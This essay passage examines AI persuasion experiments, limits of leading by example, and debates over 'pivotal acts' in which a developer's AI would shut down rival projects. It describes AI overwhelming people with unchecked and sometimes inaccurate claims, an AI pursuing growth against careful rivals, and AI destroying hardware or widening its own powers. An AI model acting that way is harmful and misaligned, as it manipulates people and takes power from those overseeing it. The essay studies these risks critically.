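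Independent judges in Dong and Yakura's experiment rated writers as more creative when the AI had suggested the ideas. As in a public goods game, each writer gains by doing something that leaves the group worse off. Towns could face the same problem if every council asks the same AI how to rebuild its junctions. Each may get a better design than its own engineers would have produced, but fewer designs will be in use, so engineers will have less to compare. The AI can't easily replace that variety by simulating many different towns. When Dong and Yakura had AI models play the writers, using each writer's real background, the most varied model produced only about 75% of the variety of the people who had worked without AI.

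An AI could do less damage by asking councils for their own plans first and then helping to improve them.

### Argument faster than people can check

Conversation differs from example as an influence because an AI can argue for a policy that nobody has tried. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI argues for policies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change among people who chatted about something unrelated. The AI figure is calculated from the AI's reported lead over the other groups.

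| Who argued for the policy | Preparation | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
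| AI | None | about 13 points |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Go players improved greatly with similar help, but the debaters improved so little that it could have been chance. They had learned the AI's method of offering many facts but could not type fast enough to use it. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

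AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and talking with the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a fundraiser.

Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But people who talk to an AI every week would not have months to forget what it said.

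An AI can still persuade people who know it is trying to. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The AI moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than political advertising usually does. Participants knew what it was trying to do, according to Nature Asia (2025). *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which some people were warned that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct their mistaken beliefs about economics. The strongest warning made people argue back more, but reduced the AI's effect by only 28%.

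Open argument is acceptable when people can check the reasons and reject bad ones. In the 2026 debates, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, too many to check in 14 minutes. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. An AI could mislead people without intending to, just because its makers rewarded it for changing minds.

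A demonstration can correct such mistakes, because people can count the injuries at a junction whatever the AI has said. But this fails if they hear about the results only from the AI. To persuade by example rather than by argument, an AI could argue no faster than a person does and let engineers or residents describe the results. Even then, its developer could decide which policies it would defend. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give power to the companies that supply AI, even if everyone had equal access to it. Real alternatives should therefore include advice from models that other organisations control.

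### Harms that example cannot prevent

An AI that met all five conditions still could not prevent some harms. On 25 January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer infected most of the machines it could reach, at least 75,000, within about ten minutes. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, and careful administrators had installed it. Their good example was free to copy, but many others had not yet followed it when the worm appeared, and it spread too fast for them to do so then.

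Administrators could learn from Slammer because it did little permanent damage, but a disaster that killed nearly everyone would leave hardly anyone to learn from it. An AI could demonstrate the danger on a small scale or in a simulation, but people who had never seen such a disaster might not be convinced.

Example also works badly when a single defector can harm everyone. If 95 of 100 towns copy a safer junction, the region gets most of the benefit. But suppose 100 laboratories are doing a dangerous experiment, and each has a 10% chance of releasing a deadly virus over the next decade. At least one release is almost certain. If a good example persuades 95 of them to stop, the chance of at least one release falls by more than half, but it is still 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, which is not safe.

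Some people want to copy an example, but their rulers won't let them. A 2020 North Korean law reportedly allows up to fifteen years in a labour camp for watching South Korean films or television. Viewers may learn a lot about how people live in the South, but they can't vote for that way of life or move there.

Rivals may also gain by ignoring a good example. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, asks whether good values can compete in the long run. He separates two problems. In an arms race, both sides might prefer to build fewer weapons, so an agreement that each can verify would help them both. A visible first step could make such an agreement easier to reach. But no agreement to slow down would appeal to an AI that wanted growth for its own sake. If burning through resources helped it expand faster, more careful AIs could lose to it.

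Less extreme rivals could also have an advantage. Judging by the 2026 experiments, an AI that keeps to human speed in an argument loses about four points to one that doesn't, and publishing its failures might put it further behind. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require strict limits on some kinds of competition. He also fears what enforcing them could involve, since whoever had that much control could become a tyrant or stop society from changing. The danger from rivals may be smaller if defence is much easier than attack, because careful actors could then keep what they have without outgrowing everyone else.

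### A narrow power to prevent disaster

These limits are the best argument for letting somebody use force in a few cases. Some people would give that power to an AI, or to the company that first builds a safe one. The AI researcher Andrew Critch sets out their argument in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). They argue that highly capable AI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe one lets every other project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. They conclude that the first group should use its AI to shut the others down, perhaps by destroying their hardware. Yudkowsky has given burning the world's AI chips as an example of an act strong enough to work.

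Critch accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, because a company with a powerful AI does not have to do everything itself. It can show the AI's abilities to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. This is a kind of leading by example, although the company is demonstrating a danger.

He also argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to attack its rivals has to hire people who can tolerate that, and they will find it hard to work with outsiders or trust new colleagues. When staff leave and talk about the plan, rivals fear an attack and race harder, with less attention to safety. If the company wins, its staff will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that relying on any single actor to produce such a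 large change is itself unsafe.

Critch thinks humanity should be able to disable the hardware of an out-of-control AI, but he objects to AI developers holding that power. One reader replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that supporters of drastic action doubt evidence will persuade governments in time, which is not a logical mistake. Whether it will seems to be the main disagreement. Another reader questioned the second step, arguing that a safe AI in the lead might protect people from unsafe ones with vaccines, better defences or threats of retaliation, without shutting down anyone who hadn't attacked.

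Giving the power to an AI would have the clear advantage of speed, but the AI would have to recognise a coming disaster. Suppose it watches 10,000 projects a year, one of which is dangerous. If it detects dangerous projects 99% of the time and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the safe ones, it will raise about 50 false alarms for each real one. That might be acceptable if each alarm led to an inspection, but not if the AI destroyed the project. The power might also expand, because an AI that decides what counts as a disaster could come to include a new law that weakened its own powers.

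Human institutions have sometimes prevented harm where example was not enough. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but only a handful of countries did the same. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits on these chemicals for its members and restricted their trade in them with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The trade restrictions weren't the only reason, since scientists had found the ozone hole in 1985 and companies were developing substitutes. Treaties can also fail. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and tested a bomb three years later.

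No treaty organisation could have met in time to stop Slammer. For harms that fast, people could write the rule in advance and let a machine apply it. American stock exchanges already halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. An AI with a similar power could suspend a suspicious program or shipment, but only for a few hours unless a court or inspector extended the suspension. Fifty false alarms a year would then be only a nuisance. This would not stop a government that refused to let inspectors in, and a short delay would not help against a virus that had already escaped.

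The AI that sets the example should probably not be the one with the power to suspend things. If a town council knew that its adviser could also shut down the town's computers, it might copy the adviser's junctions to stay on good terms with it. If a separate body held that power and answered to governments, the council would have less reason to worry about how the adviser might respond to its refusing to copy them.
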